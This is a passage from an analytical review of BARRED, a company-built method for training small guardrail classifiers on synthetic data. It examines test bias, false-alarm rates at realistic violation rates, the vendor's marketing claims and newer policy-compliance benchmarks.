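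Other researchers have found that synthetic tests can be too easy. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had language models write new versions of two reading tests, one about negation and one about quantities. The new questions often satisfied the original guidelines but were easier for language models than the questions people had written. According to *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025), synthetic tests of search engines often overestimated systems based on language models, especially when a model had also supplied the labels. GPT-4 favoured systems and queries that resembled its own output.

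Human verification may not fully correct the labels either. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked crowdworkers to label 200 excerpts from conversations about Covid-19 and vaccination in New York, using 20 possible labels. Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. GPT-4's labels had an F1 of 47 against those of people who worked without help, and 79 against those of a separate group who saw its suggestions first. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, so the whole gain came from people adopting its suggestions. The people who saw the suggestions didn't work faster, but they felt more confident.

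The effect on Mazza and Levi's tests is probably smaller. The crowdworkers' task was very subjective, and they often disagreed even without suggestions, whereas anyone can see whether a reply contains a technician's coordinates. Health advice is closer to the crowdworkers' task. The risk also depends on whether the annotator saw the proposed label before choosing one, which Mazza and Levi don't mention. They could have avoided the problem by hiding the proposed label until the annotator had chosen one, then comparing the two.

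### False alarms in real traffic

On the balanced tests, half the cases are violations. In a company's traffic, violations might be one reply in a hundred or fewer, which completely changes what an alarm means. Let s be the share of violations that the guardrail catches (its sensitivity), c the share of compliant replies that it lets through (its specificity), and v the share of replies that are violations. The share of alarms that are real is then

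sv / [sv + (1 − c)(1 − v)]

The table applies this to 10,000 replies, with a sensitivity and specificity of 96%.

| Violations in the traffic | Violations caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,800 | 200 | 96% |
| 10% | 960 | 360 | 73% |
| 1% | 96 | 396 | 20% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 400 | 2% |

When 1% of replies are violations, only about one in five replies the guardrail flags is a real violation. The guardrail performs no worse than it did on the balanced test, but there are now 99 compliant replies for every violation, and it wrongly flags 4% of the compliant ones. If it blocks every reply it flags, then in 10,000 replies it stops 96 violations and blocks almost 400 harmless answers. That may be acceptable for a rule about employees' locations but not for one about repeated messages.

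The 96% is also an assumption, because Mazza and Levi report accuracy but not how many errors were missed violations and how many were false alarms. The best student made about six errors on repeated messages. If all six were false alarms and half the cases were compliant, only 12% of alarms would be real at a violation rate of 1%. If all six were missed violations, there might be hardly any false alarms.

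The tests are too small to settle this. For half the alarms to be real at that rate, the guardrail would have to flag no more than about 1% of compliant replies. Even if it raised no false alarms on 79 compliant cases, its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4%. To rule out a rate above 1%, a company would need to see no alarms on about 300 compliant replies. These are the easy ones to collect, since they make up nearly all of the company's logs.

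A company with several rules has a bigger problem, because each of BARRED's students enforces only one rule. Suppose the company has 16 rules and uses a separate student for each, and every student has a false-alarm rate of 4%. If their errors are independent, 48% of fully compliant replies will be flagged by at least one student. Mazza and Levi list training one student on several labels as future work.

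Raising the threshold at which the student gives an alarm would reduce false alarms, but the student would miss more violations. Another remedy is to send only the flagged replies to a slower model, much as OpenAI does with its own classifiers. In the 1% example, the second model would check 492 replies instead of 10,000. If it were also right 96% of the time and its errors were independent of the student's, 92 real alarms and 16 false ones would remain, so 85% of the alarms would be real. GPT-5-mini would be a poor choice for the second model because the student learned from its judgements and may share its mistakes.

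Accuracy on unbalanced tests can also understate what training achieved. In the JPMorgan Chase tests of Fence, which used real queries labelled by people, 154 of the 200 queries for the off-topic guardrail were safe. Lakara and colleagues report that the untrained 1-billion-parameter model had the highest accuracy, at 77%, while the trained version had 76%. A guardrail that never raised an alarm would also score 77%. The F1 averaged over both classes, which is a much better measure of the effect of training, was 44 for the untrained model and 66 for the trained one.

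### The company behind the method

Plurai, where Mazza and Levi work, sells guardrails built with the method. Its listing on the product-launch website Product Hunt (*Plurai*, 2026) gives the launch date as April 29, 2026, the same date as the preprint. The listing advertises "over 43% fewer failures", an eighth of the cost of using a GPT model as judge, and answers in under 100 milliseconds.

On the Product Hunt launch page, Ilan from Plurai says the comparison is with GPT-5. The paper tests GPT-5-mini but not GPT-5, and it doesn't measure cost or speed. Across all eight test sets in the paper, the trained GPT-4.1-nano made about 68 errors and GPT-5-mini about 121. This 43% reduction may be the source of the company's number. If so, almost three quarters of the reduction comes from health advice, and customers with other kinds of rules should expect a smaller reduction. Another commenter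 explaining the method on the page wrote that a 3-billion-parameter model beats prompted judges on edge cases, but the student of that size was less accurate than GPT-5-mini on three of the four human-made tests.

The product adds a step to the paper's method. According to Plurai's replies on the page, when the small model and a prompted judge disagree about real traffic, the case goes back through the debate and into the next round of training. This could fill some of the gaps in purely synthetic data, but the company hasn't published results for it. One customer review on the page praises the guardrail's accuracy but gives no numbers.

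The results could be right despite the commercial interest, and Mazza and Levi have made them easier to check by publishing their code and datasets. But they chose the rules, expanded the tests and selected the competing models, and nobody outside the company seems to have published a replication. The closest independent evidence is Fence, which supports training small models on synthetic examples but doesn't test debate.

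### Newer models

The strongest prompted models in the comparison date from 2025, and better ones have since appeared. In the timed comparison by Kazemi Rad and colleagues, Gemma 4, a general open model with 26 billion parameters, had an F1 of 88.8, two points above gpt-oss-safeguard-20B at its best setting, and took half as long per check. So gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, a specialised guardrail that BARRED's students were compared with, is no longer a particularly strong baseline. However, the AgentPolicyForge tests included prompted models from 2026, and a guard trained on generated data still missed the fewest violations.

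*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer general models and five guardrails, but no BARRED student, on 1,000 conversations. Each conversation comes with policies at three levels of difficulty. At the simplest level, a policy has about 16 separate rules. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, and the hardest rewrites everything using invented concepts. A model has to name exactly the rules that the conversation violates. GPT-5.5 did this in 54.0% of cases at the simplest level, 35.3% at the next, and 12.9% at the hardest.

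These numbers are much worse than BARRED's, but an answer here counts as wrong if any of its 16 verdicts is wrong. Zhang and colleagues also had models judge each rule separately, which is closer to BARRED's task. Their error figures imply that GPT-5.5 then got about 5% of individual verdicts wrong at the simplest level, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20B about 6%. About half of those rules are distractors that the conversation doesn't trigger, so many of the verdicts are easy, and these results don't show that either model would reach 95% on the GPS test.

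On simple rules, GPT-5.5 was only slightly better than the much smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20B. When the rules had exceptions and conditions, GPT-5.5 found the exact set of violated rules in 51.5% of cases, compared with 28.4% for the smaller model, even though both judged one rule at a time. Newer models may therefore help little with a rule as simple as the one about GPS coordinates, but a lot once the company adds an exception for emergencies and a condition about the employee's consent. None of the rules in Mazza and Levi's tests has exceptions or conditions like these. A trained student might learn the exceptions from its examples if the generator wrote enough of them and GPT-5-mini judged them correctly.
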